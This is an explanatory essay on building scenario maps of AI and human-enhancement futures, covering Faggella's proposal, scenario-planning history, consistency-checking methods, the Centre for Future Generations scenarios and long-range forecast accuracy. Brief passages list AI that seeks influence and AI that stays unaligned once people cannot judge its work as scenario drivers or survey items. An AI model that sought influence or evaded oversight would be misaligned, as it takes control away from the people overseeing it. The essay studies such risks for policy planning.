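# Mapping preferable and non-preferable futures of intelligence over 20 to 200 years

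## The proposal and the ideas it builds on

A scenario map of intelligence is a set of scenarios for how human and artificial minds might develop, with the branch points that lead to each scenario and a rating of how desirable it is. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, not a prediction that it will. A branch point is a choice or event that makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, such as a treaty on AI research or the first brain implant that safely improves memory. Governments and international bodies would use the map to decide which kinds of AI and human enhancement to encourage, delay or forbid over a period from about 20 to 200 years ahead.

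This form of the idea comes from Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj and hosts the interview series The Trajectory. He set it out in an Emerj essay, *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*. The title borrows from the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which member states adopted for 2030 and which cover poverty, hunger, education and other matters.

### Faggella's essay

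Faggella has no quarrel with the UN goals. His point is that they mostly aim to relieve suffering, which hardly anyone opposes, and that they give no guidance once technology begins to change the human condition itself. He asks whether a planet of slightly happier people is really the highest goal anyone can imagine for a century from now. Four hypotheses follow, which he presupposes and does not argue for:

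1. Much of humanity will become cognitively enhanced in the next 20 to 40 years.
2. Humanity is reasonably likely to develop superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, within the 21st century.
3. Humanity, like every species before it, will either die out or turn into something else.
4. Humanity is amoral, and has an incentive to fight whenever fighting serves its aims.

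The argument does not depend on all four equally. The third is hard to dispute, but it has no date, and on an evolutionary timescale it would not be urgent for anyone now alive. The first two make planning urgent, and either would be enough. If superintelligence arrives this century, the case for planning holds even if few people ever alter their brains. The fourth is a problem for Faggella, because a species that fights whenever fighting benefits it has no obvious reason to keep an agreement about the year 2150. He replies that foresight might let states arrange their incentives so that cooperation benefits them, provided they do it before an arms race is under way.

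Faggella draws two questions from the hypotheses and calls them the only major ones: what is a beneficial transition beyond humanity, and how do we get there without destroying ourselves? Many readers will object to the first because it assumes that something should come after present humanity, and Faggella is not neutral on this. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* counts him among the people who want AI to become a "worthy successor" to humankind, and quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's warning that those who would have humans step aside for AI are few but hold positions of great influence. However, people can use the map without sharing that view. In one of the essay's example futures, humanity bans brain augmentation and limits AI so that people as they are now stay dominant for as long as possible, and anyone who prefers that future could argue for marking it as the good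 one.

The essay proposes two global goals. Under the first, nations would jointly develop near-term and long-term scenarios and sort them into "probably beneficial" and "probably detrimental". Faggella sets no final destination because, he argues, change never stops. He speaks of "constellations" of scenarios to steer towards or away from. In *Anders Sandberg*, an episode of his interview series, he calls them "preferable and non-preferable futures", and that wording has remained in use.

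The second goal is international transparency and steering, meaning that an international body can see what companies and states are building and that research follows priorities the nations have agreed on. Faggella cites nuclear and chemical weapons agreements as limited precedents and concedes that AI is harder to monitor than either, because nobody can inspect the code on every computer, especially offline ones. Inspectors would have to monitor measurable proxies for dangerous research, and he leaves open which ones. The two goals depend on each other, because inspectors need agreed scenarios to know what to look for, and a state could sign the map and ignore it if there were no inspectors.

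Faggella expects a shared map to bring four benefits. Nations would not have to repeat one another's experiments. Everyone would know more about coming risks and opportunities. States that disagree about something, such as gene-edited children, might be less likely to fight over it. And there would be a single process for changing course, which he hopes would be democratic or at least peaceful.

Duplication has benefits as well as drawbacks. Two laboratories that run the same experiment waste money, but they also catch each other's mistakes, and two countries with different rules on brain implants let everybody else compare the results. The argument about conflict is also incomplete. Faggella expects nations, political parties and religious groups to clash over which futures to pursue, and negotiating a map would make them clash sooner. He is betting that an early dispute between negotiators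 would do less harm than a later one between armed rivals. That seems reasonable, but the essay's only evidence for it is the weapons precedents.

Faggella concedes that a unified approach is likely, but "by no means certain", to bring better outcomes than a disjointed one. He calls the hope for such an approach "unreasonably optimistic" and adds that many people once thought the United Nations impossible. He expects both strong and weak states to push for rules that suit them.

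### Scenarios, forecasts and the futures cone

A forecast states that something will happen, or will happen with a given probability, by a given time. "AI will do most office work by 2035, with a probability of 60 per cent" is a forecast, and in 2035 people can compare it with what happened. A scenario is a story about a possible future, such as one in which AI does most office work by 2035, governments tax the firms that own the machines, and half the population stops working. Its author has not said it will happen, so a different outcome would not by itself refute it. Readers have to judge it on whether its steps are consistent with each other and whether it raises something they had missed. The European Environment Agency also uses "scenario" for what might happen and "forecast" for what will.

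*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario" and found a good deal of agreement, despite futurists' decades-old complaint that nobody agrees on what the word means. The definitions generally describe a scenario as a possible and plausible story that is set in the future and concerns outside forces. It also belongs to a set whose members are real alternatives to one another. Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on a single school of scenario planning, which may account for some of the agreement. Presenting scenarios as a set is still useful, because readers easily mistake a single scenario for a forecast.

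Scenarios also differ in the question they start from. Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, distinguish three questions: what will happen, what can happen, and how someone can reach a specific target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these to predictive, explorative and normative ways of thinking. An exploratory scenario begins in the present and works forwards to what could happen. A normative scenario begins with a wanted or unwanted future and works out how it could come about. Börjeson and colleagues count forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do, though they acknowledge that the early scenario writers would have objected. The narrower usage, which excludes forecasts, is clearer. A scenario map needs exploratory work to find the futures and normative work to determine how to reach or prevent them.

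The best-known picture of all this is the futures cone. Its tip is the present, and it widens with time because more and more different futures become open. The foresight researcher Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces its categories to a 1978 taxonomy by Henchey and its shape to Charles Taylor, who drew a "cone of plausibility" for the US Army War College in 1990. Hancock and Bezold put the two together in 1994. Henchey's four classes are the core of it:

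- Possible futures might happen, perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet. Voros gives warp drive as an example.
- Plausible futures could happen, given what people now understand about physics and society.
- Probable futures are likely to happen, usually because current trends lead there.
- Preferable futures are those that somebody thinks ought to happen.

Every probable future in the first three classes is also plausible, and every plausible one is also possible. Preference is separate from likelihood, so a person may want a future that trends already point to or one that most people find absurd. Voros adds a "shadow" class of futures that people think nobody should ever allow, which corresponds to Faggella's non-preferable futures. He also stresses that all the classes reflect present-day judgements and that ideas move between them. The 1969 Moon landing, for example, was once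 considered preposterous and is now history.

Marking scenarios only by desirability leaves out how probable they are. Two equally bad scenarios call for very different amounts of effort if one is probable and the other barely possible, but a government couldn't tell them apart on a map that shows only how bad they are.

### From RAND to Shell to government

Herman Kahn, an American strategist, began writing scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. He wrote about how a nuclear war might start, escalate and stop. The word "scenario" came from the theatre by way of Hollywood. Spaniol and Rowland repeat one account that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it after film studios had dropped it in favour of "screenplay", and that Kahn liked it because it emphasised storytelling over forecasting.

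Kahn left RAND, founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and began studying society at large. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which contained predictions as well as scenarios. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967), an extract adapted from the book, argues that writing a scenario forces analysts to face details they could skip in abstract analysis, and gives them a feeling for the "branching points dependent upon critical choices". Some critics said scenarios were divorced from reality. Kahn replied that nobody can be sure of this when the reality does not exist yet, and that an unrealistic scenario is a fault in that scenario, not in the method. He valued plausibility but warned against considering only the most plausible cases, because sequences of events often look implausible even after they happen. This defence perhaps protects scenarios too well, since critics have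 few objections left if they may not fault a scenario for failing to happen and should not fault it much for being far-fetched.

Kahn ultimately wanted scenarios to set out several futures and the routes to them so that "one may see better what is to be avoided or facilitated" (quoted in Aligica, *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*). Applied to intelligence, this is very nearly Faggella's first goal, half a century earlier. A French school was doing similar work at the time. In *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) name Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel as its founders and say it was interested in what should happen, whereas the Americans came to emphasise probability.

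The oil company Shell brought the method into business. In the 1960s Shell planned six years ahead with a computer system that, Wilkinson and Kupers report, got a lot wrong even over that period. In 1967 two of its planners, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, joined an exercise at Kahn's institute that looked ahead to 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the scenario archives in Oxford, describes the two worlds the exercise produced. In one, which Shell named the Belle Epoque, trade and growth continued. In the other, the "world of internal contradictions", protectionism grew, governments took control of oil, and the big oil companies withered. Shell's own scenarios of 1971 and 1972 raised the possibility that oil-producing countries would gain power over the market and cut production. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, and an Arab oil embargo followed. Shell (2013)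 recalls that its managers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

That sentence has probably done more to promote scenario planning than any theory has, but it should be treated with some caution. *Ghost in a Shell* points out that Wack himself publicised the claim that the 1972 scenarios let Shell foresee the price rise, and that the historians who wrote the company's official history were on its payroll. The archives also show that planners passed the first scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to OPEC, the producers' cartel, and used later ones to look for divisions among its members. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both used to work for Shell, think well of the practice, yet they report that senior managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company nearly shut the operation down at least three times. The record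 supports the more modest claim that some people at Shell had thought hard about a supply crisis before one came, but it is much less clear how much money or trouble this saved.

Shell generally declined to prefer one scenario over another because, in the words of Wilkinson and Kupers, "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell". Faggella's scenario map breaks this rule on purpose by marking which futures are preferable. The archives suggest that Shell broke it too. *Ghost in a Shell* finds that the planners behind the 1972 scenarios presented a renewed Belle Epoque as desirable, with the West, led by its multinationals, showing the way forward. Readers who believed that Shell had no preferences had no reason to look for them. Marking preferences openly at least lets opponents dispute them. Shell's preferred future also had a secure place for oil companies, which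 is a warning that a map's preferences may reflect the interests of whoever draws it.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, explained that planners wanted a new method because forecasts, which had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, failed more often and sometimes spectacularly from the early 1970s. Public bodies had the same problem, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, took up scenarios in the same period as Shell. The Netherlands later wrote the practice into law. The Dutch agency PBL has a statutory duty to publish periodic outlook studies on the environment, nature and spatial planning, according to its report *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019). This is a closer precedent than Shell for having a public body maintain a map of intelligence.

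### Why intelligence, and why 20 to 200 years

Most current policy concerns AI, but Faggella writes about intelligence more broadly because he expects minds to change in more than one way. Brain-computer interfaces or gene editing could produce people who think much faster or better than anyone does today, and he considers these enhanced humans alongside artificial minds in his essay. Uploaded minds belong on the map for the same reason. An uploaded mind would be a working copy of a person's brain that runs as software, so it wouldn't fit neatly into either category.

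The wider scope lets the map include futures that a map of AI alone would leave out, such as one in which some countries ban brain enhancement, others promote it, and within two generations the enhanced hold most of the power. It also lets the map show how one route affects another, such as when a strict limit on AI makes enhancement more attractive to a state that wants an advantage.

Nearly all experience with scenarios is near the 20-year end of this range or below it. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, Shell's scenarios typically cover 15 to 30 years, and the Sustainable Development Goals covered 15. Few institutions have ever planned for 100 years, let alone 200. Present choices still matter over this range because some of them may be hard to undo. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* discusses events that could force civilisation into one trajectory, meaning the path a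 society takes through time rather than its state at one date. Its suggestions include delaying decisions about the governance of space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Faggella's second goal is in tension with this advice, because a permanent international body that steers all research on intelligence could itself become impossible to change.

Faggella needed to assume only that superintelligence was reasonably likely at some point this century. Other forecasts are much sooner. The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?* describes a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, as a strong case for AGI (AI that does most valuable cognitive work as well as people do) within two years. It also quotes his expectation of superintelligence by the end of the decade. A map that begins 20 years out begins in the 2040s. If such forecasts are even roughly right,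 the event the map is meant to prepare for will already have happened by then, and the most important branch points lie between now and the map's starting point.

The map therefore has to include the years before its nominal start, and its makers have to work fast. Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (January 2026) likewise urges an early start on governance in general, because global rules for AGI will be so hard to achieve. The United Nations took about three years, from 2012 to 2015, to settle the Sustainable Development Goals, even though hardly anyone opposes them.

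## Building the scenarios: drivers, combinations and consistency checks

Faggella wants nations to develop scenarios together, but his essay gives no procedure. Futures researchers have several procedures, most of which follow the same steps. Researchers first list the drivers, the factors that distinguish one future from another. They keep the drivers that matter and drop those that follow from others. They then give each remaining driver a few possible values, list every combination of values and discard the combinations that make no sense. Finally, they group the rest by similarity and write a story for each group.

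Suppose the builders of a map of intelligence futures pick three yes-or-no drivers: whether AI can carry out its own research, whether memory-enhancing brain implants are widely available, and whether a treaty caps the power of AI systems. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and each further driver doubles the number. Builders therefore want causally independent drivers. "AI causes mass unemployment" would be a poor fourth driver because it depends heavily on what AI can do, so many of the eight new combinations would be impossible.

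Planners can also drop a driver because its value is already settled. Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, reports that Wack's team at Shell had worked out by 1972 that demand for oil was far outrunning supply, and that only ten years of low economic growth would close the gap. The team treated rising prices as predetermined and left out every future in which oil stayed cheap.

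The choice of values for each driver depends on how far ahead the scenarios reach. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) builds scenarios for the next 1,000 years to help astronomers decide what signs of alien technology to look for. It uses values as broad as "scarcity" or "non-scarcity" and rule by one, few, all or none, because today's ideologies may not exist by then. A study of the next five years can use a precise threshold, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, which anyone can check but which may mean nothing in 2060. A map that runs from 20 to 200 years probably needs both broad and precise values.

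### Grids, morphological analysis and cross-impacts

The two-axis grid is the most familiar way to combine drivers. The builders pick the two drivers they consider most uncertain, cross them, and write a story for each of the four quadrants. The grid belongs to the Shell tradition, and its great advantage is that people can remember it. Johansen cites the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden's advice that decision makers can work with four scenarios at most. The drawback is that every other driver disappears or becomes background detail. For example, a grid with fast or slow AI on one axis and one or many AI powers on the other leaves out enhanced humans.

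Johansen, who works on Norwegian defence planning, also objects that scenario builders in the Shell tradition reason forwards from present trends through a chain of causes. He argues that wars, revolutions and accidents seldom happen that way. His alternative is morphological analysis, in which planners list the possible values of several drivers, generate every combination and discard the inconsistent ones. According to Ritchey, who later helped to computerise the method, the astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered it at the California Institute of Technology in the 1930s and 1940s.

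Six drivers with four values each give 4,096 combinations, too many to examine one at a time. Builders instead check the 240 pairs of values from different drivers and remove every combination that contains an inconsistent pair. A pair is inconsistent if the two values contradict each other or if the facts make them very unlikely to occur together. Johansen reports that these checks often remove more than 90 per cent of combinations. In his example, four drivers (the actor, its goal, its method and its means) produce six classes of threat to Norway, from strategic attack to ordinary crime.

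Checking only pairs misses combinations of three values that are compatible two at a time but impossible together. The method also leaves out cause and effect. It can show that a terrorist attack with certain means is a coherent possibility, but not what would lead to one.

In cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Hayward introduced in 1968, experts judge how strongly each development would promote or hinder each of the others, and a calculation turns their judgements into scenarios. Critics objected that the method applied complicated arithmetic to rough opinions. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a simpler version from 2001 that needs only addition.

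He illustrates it with five acquaintances who may agree with a statement, reject it or be indifferent. Scores from −3 to +3 record who influences whom. Take the scenario in which Tom is indifferent, Ray and Helen agree, and Nancy and Max disagree. Helen's view adds 3 to Tom's score for agreeing and Max's view subtracts 2. Tom's total is 1 for agreeing, 0 for indifference and −1 for disagreeing, so he ought to agree, and the scenario is inconsistent. In general, a scenario *z* passes only if every driver *j* is in the state that the others favour most:

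Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for every state *l* of driver *j*

Here Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the score for how driver *i*, when in state *k*, affects state *l* of driver *j*. Of the 243 possible scenarios, two pass. In one, everyone is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray don't influence each other directly, but they share an opinion in both scenarios, which a check of pairs would have missed.

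This method finds arrangements that keep themselves stable, so it handles upheaval poorly. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) acknowledge that it does not model breaks in how a system works, and that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still be incoherent as a story. The first limit is serious for a map of intelligence, because the old influence scores could well stop applying after superintelligence.

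*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) objects that morphological and cross-impact methods both produce end states rather than sequences of events. In its example, a cartel imposes an oil embargo and later splits. Each step looks fine by itself, because the cartel was united when it imposed the embargo and a united cartel can split. But the story now has a divided cartel enforcing an embargo, and only a check on the whole sequence catches the mistake. A scenario map needs such checks because its branch points are events in a sequence.

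### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* in July 2025 and documented in unusual detail how it built the scenarios. The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025. CFG chose morphological analysis because it wanted more than two axes, and its staff started with 25 drivers whose values could change major decisions on policy, investment or research.

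They then removed drivers that sat too early or too late in the chain of causes. A global recession went because it matters mainly through its effect on AI funding, and job losses went because they depend on how autonomous AI becomes. Another casualty was the US presidential election of November 2024, which took place during the project. (The published tables list only 22 of the 25.) Nine yes-or-no drivers remained, some with thresholds that events have since overtaken:

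- AI agents reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps.
- AI can speed up AI research and development at least threefold.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- A known method keeps AI aligned with its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
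- Powerful open-weight models exist, meaning models that anyone can download and run.
- The American and Chinese governments are both running big projects to win an AI race.
- At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, China and the EU, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

Nine such drivers give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG published four rules for discarding some of them. Two rules apply to futures in which AI cannot automate research; one discards those with unsolved alignment as less critical, and the other discards those with a US–China race as unrealistic. The third rule discards futures with a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead but no safety agreement. The fourth discards one combination of open-weight models and guardrails. No driver appears in more than one row of the table below, so the number of combinations left is the product of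 the rows.

| Drivers that the rules connect | Combinations before | Combinations after |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, alignment, US–China race | 8 | 5 |
| Front-runner, narrow US lead, safety agreement | 8 | 7 |
| Open-weight models, guardrails | 4 | 3 |
| Useful agents (no rule) | 2 | 2 |
| All nine | 512 | 210 |

The rules reduce the set from 512 combinations to 210. The rest of the reduction, to CFG's final set of about ten narratives, came from judgement. Staff grouped similar combinations, decided which situations the set had to include, and asked whether changing one driver would alter the lesson for policymakers. They expected from the start that readers could take in only about ten scenarios.

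Half the combinations include automated AI research before the consistency rules are applied. Afterwards, 168 of the remaining 210 do, because two of the rules remove only futures without it. These counts are not probabilities, but anyone choosing scenarios from the remaining combinations will be looking mostly at fast futures.

CFG's written rule on open weights contradicts the code printed beside it. The written rule excludes combinations in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, while the code excludes those in which the models' guardrails fail, which is the misuse case. Each version removes one combination in four, so the total is 210 either way. CFG presumably meant the written rule, because one ending in its published set, *The future of AI*, has hackers exploiting an open-weight model after others break its guardrails. CFG explains that it left out the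 safe case because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because safety is unlikely. That is reasonable in a study of risks, but a map of preferable futures should include the safe case, since many people would like to steer towards powerful AI that is both open and safe.

The front-runner rule has a similar problem. Read literally, "less than a year ahead" includes an American developer that trails a Chinese one, so the rule removes every future in which a Chinese developer leads by a year and no agreement exists. The think tank probably did not intend this.

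Outside experts then critiqued the drafts. CFG reports a group of 20 from academia, civil society and government, with no direct industry affiliations. Its appendix names 18, including three of its own senior fellows. Early drafts assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Reviewers argued that a long, wary rivalry was just as worth considering, so the final arms race scenario includes both endings.

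The published set has five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG presents the five by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate. This is very close to a two-axis grid, even though CFG worked with nine drivers. The alternative endings keep some of what a grid loses. In "Plateau", for example, AI progress stalls, and the endings differ on whether open models bring wide access or a wave of cyberattacks.

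Staff wrote the stories year by year, and scenarios with similar beginnings share the same text until an event separates them. A scenario map needs branch points like these, but they appeared only at the writing stage because the table of combinations contains no events. CFG considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously on its own terms.

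### An earlier attempt by survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used a survey for *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, whereas the think tank later relied on its staff. Their framework has 14 drivers, including AI capability, the speed of the transition, race dynamics and international governance. Each driver has three or four possible values, giving 15,116,544 combinations. They recruited respondents from AI companies, universities, government and online alignment forums, and asked them to rate each value separately for impact and likelihood. They received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood.

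In 2022, respondents gave the highest impact scores, out of 100, to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in AI capability (88), an AI arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). They rated the likelihood of a fast takeoff at only 45. Among timelines for the arrival of advanced AI, 20 to 40 years scored 66, over 40 years scored 43, and under 20 years scored 42. Expectations have changed a lot since then.

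Kilian and colleagues turned ratings into scenarios by averaging the scores of each pair of values and using a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups. In "Balancing Act", nations are inward-looking and AI is weak. In "Accelerating Change", technology companies gain power as states lose it. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", general intelligence emerges from many connected systems. In "Emergence", the least likely and most dangerous scenario, a fast takeoff happens outside the West during an arms race.

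Averaging the likelihoods is a mistake, or at least no substitute for a consistency check. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. If these are probabilities, the pair cannot be more likely than the less likely of the two, so its likelihood should be at most 0.51. More importantly, nobody asked the respondents which values belong together. The algorithm grouped values with similar scores, so developments that people considered equally alarming tended to end up in the same scenario. This probably explains why the four scenarios run so neatly from mild to catastrophic. It also made the method unlikely to combine a fast takeoff with strong international governance, which is an important possibility for anyone hoping to steer the outcome.

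The ratings are more useful than the scenarios. They show which developments specialists feared most at the time, and a scenario builder could use them to decide which drivers to keep.

### One detailed timeline or several branches

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, follows one detailed course of events rather than a large set of scenarios. AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, and the story splits near the end into a race and a slowdown. The AI Futures Project offered it as roughly its best guess and has since revised the dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had written a similar single timeline in 2021 called *What 2026 looks like*.

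A single timeline has to show how each step leads to the next, which a table of combinations does not. It also includes specific details that readers can later compare with events. But readers learn almost nothing about other routes, and the detail can make the one described seem more likely than it is.

Detailed timelines and branching scenarios work well together. CFG drew early ideas for its drivers, such as the supply of computing power and competition between organisations, from Kokotajlo's 2021 timeline. It also used the computing projections in *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its own. Builders of a longer map could likewise use detailed timelines to discover which factors matter and a set of branches to explore what happens if those factors develop differently.

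### What language models do in scenario work

Workshops have time for only a few drivers and can seldom be repeated when conditions change, so scenario builders have begun to automate parts of the work. Haqq-Misra and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude to write short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair of values. Claude saved them a good deal of time but made some wrong assessments. They checked every pair and made the decisions themselves.

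Ross and Ross delegated almost everything to one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played a panel of five experts on Germany's energy system up to 2050. The simulated panel chose 15 drivers with three states each and scored how every state affects every other. This takes 1,890 scores, which few human panels would be willing to give. A program then ran 10,000 simulated paths, adding random disturbances. The transcripts come to more than 250,000 words, and readers can use them to look up the argument behind any score, which is rarely possible with human workshops.

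The instructions told the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. But one model wrote all five parts, so their disagreements are weak evidence of where real specialists would differ. Ross and Ross suggest that several models could share the roles, though models trained on similar text may have similar blind spots. Ross and Ross also had ten simulated stakeholders, including "Industry" and "Civil Society", negotiate which path Germany should prefer. This is a more doubtful use of a model than helping people fill in a table of influences, because a country's citizens have good reason to choose its preferred future themselves. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, likewise argues that AI should support policymakers' judgement and not replace it.

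Polyscene builds scenarios with automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. Abdelwahed and colleagues chose it over language models because the narratives those models write read smoothly but often contradict themselves. An analyst specifies which events can occur, what each requires and what each changes, and the program finds every outcome it can reach within a set number of events. In one test, it started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. It produced eight scenarios, and five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs had actually gone to war by the start of 2026, and none of the other ten had.

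That is a good result for so small a set, but the researchers built the system after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced which countries and events they included. A companion test on shipping captured the Suez Canal blockage of 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

Models also write up the results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that reviews forecasting methods but does not offer its own scenario set. The lead researcher supplied outlines, and the team sent the models' drafts back for revision dozens of times. The drafts cited papers that did not exist, confused distinct concepts and overstated the confidence expressed in sources,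 so the team checked every reference against the original. Sarma and colleagues noticed no consistent slant in the errors, although they allow that the models might share blind spots. They say the arrangement let a small team cover a large literature quickly.

### Whose idea of plausible?

All these methods discard futures, and the main objection is that scenario builders discard whatever conflicts with their own picture of the world. The 1,000-year study by Haqq-Misra and colleagues is a good example. They began with 16 combinations of economy, politics and society and kept three. None of the three includes rule by none, so they apparently found a thousand years without organised global politics inconceivable. Nor does any combine abundance with a single ruler. A map of intelligence should include that combination, since advanced AI might supply both the abundance and the means of control.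 They also cut 360 combinations of technology to 11, partly because they applied a stricter standard than they had to the first 16. They excluded human extinction from the start because their purpose was to study working civilisations.

Defenders can answer that every way of imagining the future relies on assumptions, and that publishing a rule lets other people see them. This is a strong reply. Readers can see the oddities in CFG's rules only because it published them, whereas a novelist or minister who never thought of a Chinese front-runner would leave no trace of the omission. But the reply applies only to the steps that scenario builders write down. CFG explains in general terms how it grouped its 210 combinations, but doesn't give a reason for how it treated each one.

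Outside reviewers also help, as the second ending to the arms race scenario shows, but less so if they all come from the same circle. Kokotajlo led *AI 2027*, reviewed the think tank's drafts and gave feedback on the RAND report, on which Kilian also commented. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among studies by unconnected people would be. A map meant to represent all nations would benefit more from reviewers who come from other countries than its builders and have different expectations about AI than from a dozen more who share both.

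Automation does not solve the problem either. Polyscene ignores likelihood when it searches, so it has no bias towards familiar futures, but it cannot produce an event that the analyst left out. Randomly varying the influence scores, as Ross and Ross do, can reveal which scenarios depend on an uncertain score, but not whether a driver is missing.

The most practical response is to remove the rules one at a time and see which combinations return. One rule is that the United States and China would not race unless AI could automate its own research. This is open to doubt, because the superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons, which never improved themselves. Removing the rule raises the number of combinations from 210 to 252. In the 42 extra combinations, the two governments spend heavily on AI that is no longer improving quickly. If a scenario builder finds even one of these believable, the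 map is missing a scenario it should include.

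## What can be known 20, 50 and 200 years ahead

Consistency checks remove futures that make no sense, but they don't show how likely the others are. A map covering a longer period will also need at least rough probabilities. How far to trust these depends on how accurate past forecasts over decades have been. There is little evidence of this, because few people have made forecasts for 20 years or more ahead that were precise enough to score, and no comparable record exists for 200 years.

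### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

Besides its scenarios, Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". They wrote that a responsible expert would argue for the great likelihood of each one, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, checked the list after the date had passed. Eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating fell within the top two grades, and about 45 per cent met that standard. Satellite broadcasts to homes and business use of computers were among the highest-rated forecasts,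 while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any of the other eight fields. Albright asks whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. That would help in mapping the futures of intelligence, but a field picked out afterwards as the best of nine will usually look more predictable than it is. The computing forecasts that scored best were also about which machines people would have, not how those machines would change work or politics.

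Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy thinks the overall figure is hard to interpret, partly because there is no baseline (*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, 2016). Nobody asked other informed people in the 1960s to judge the same 100 items. If most engineers already expected satellite television, Kahn and Wiener deserve little credit for predicting it. Many items were also vague. The panel disagreed widely about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", for example, which almost any new exercise class might satisfy. Kahn and Wiener also wrote elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

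Muehlhauser still concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, based on a second list in the book. They described its 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If every item on the first list was likelier than every item on the second, they must have given each of the first list's 100 items more than 83 per cent. They may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole, though. But even if they had expected just 65 of the 100 to come true, they would have overestimated by 20.

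### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose variables that change rarely, because nobody can be expected to name an American president 25 years ahead. In both years they asked how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. In 1997 they also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions.

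Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, 11 specialised in nuclear weapons or their spread and nine in borders and secession. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

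| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predict no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

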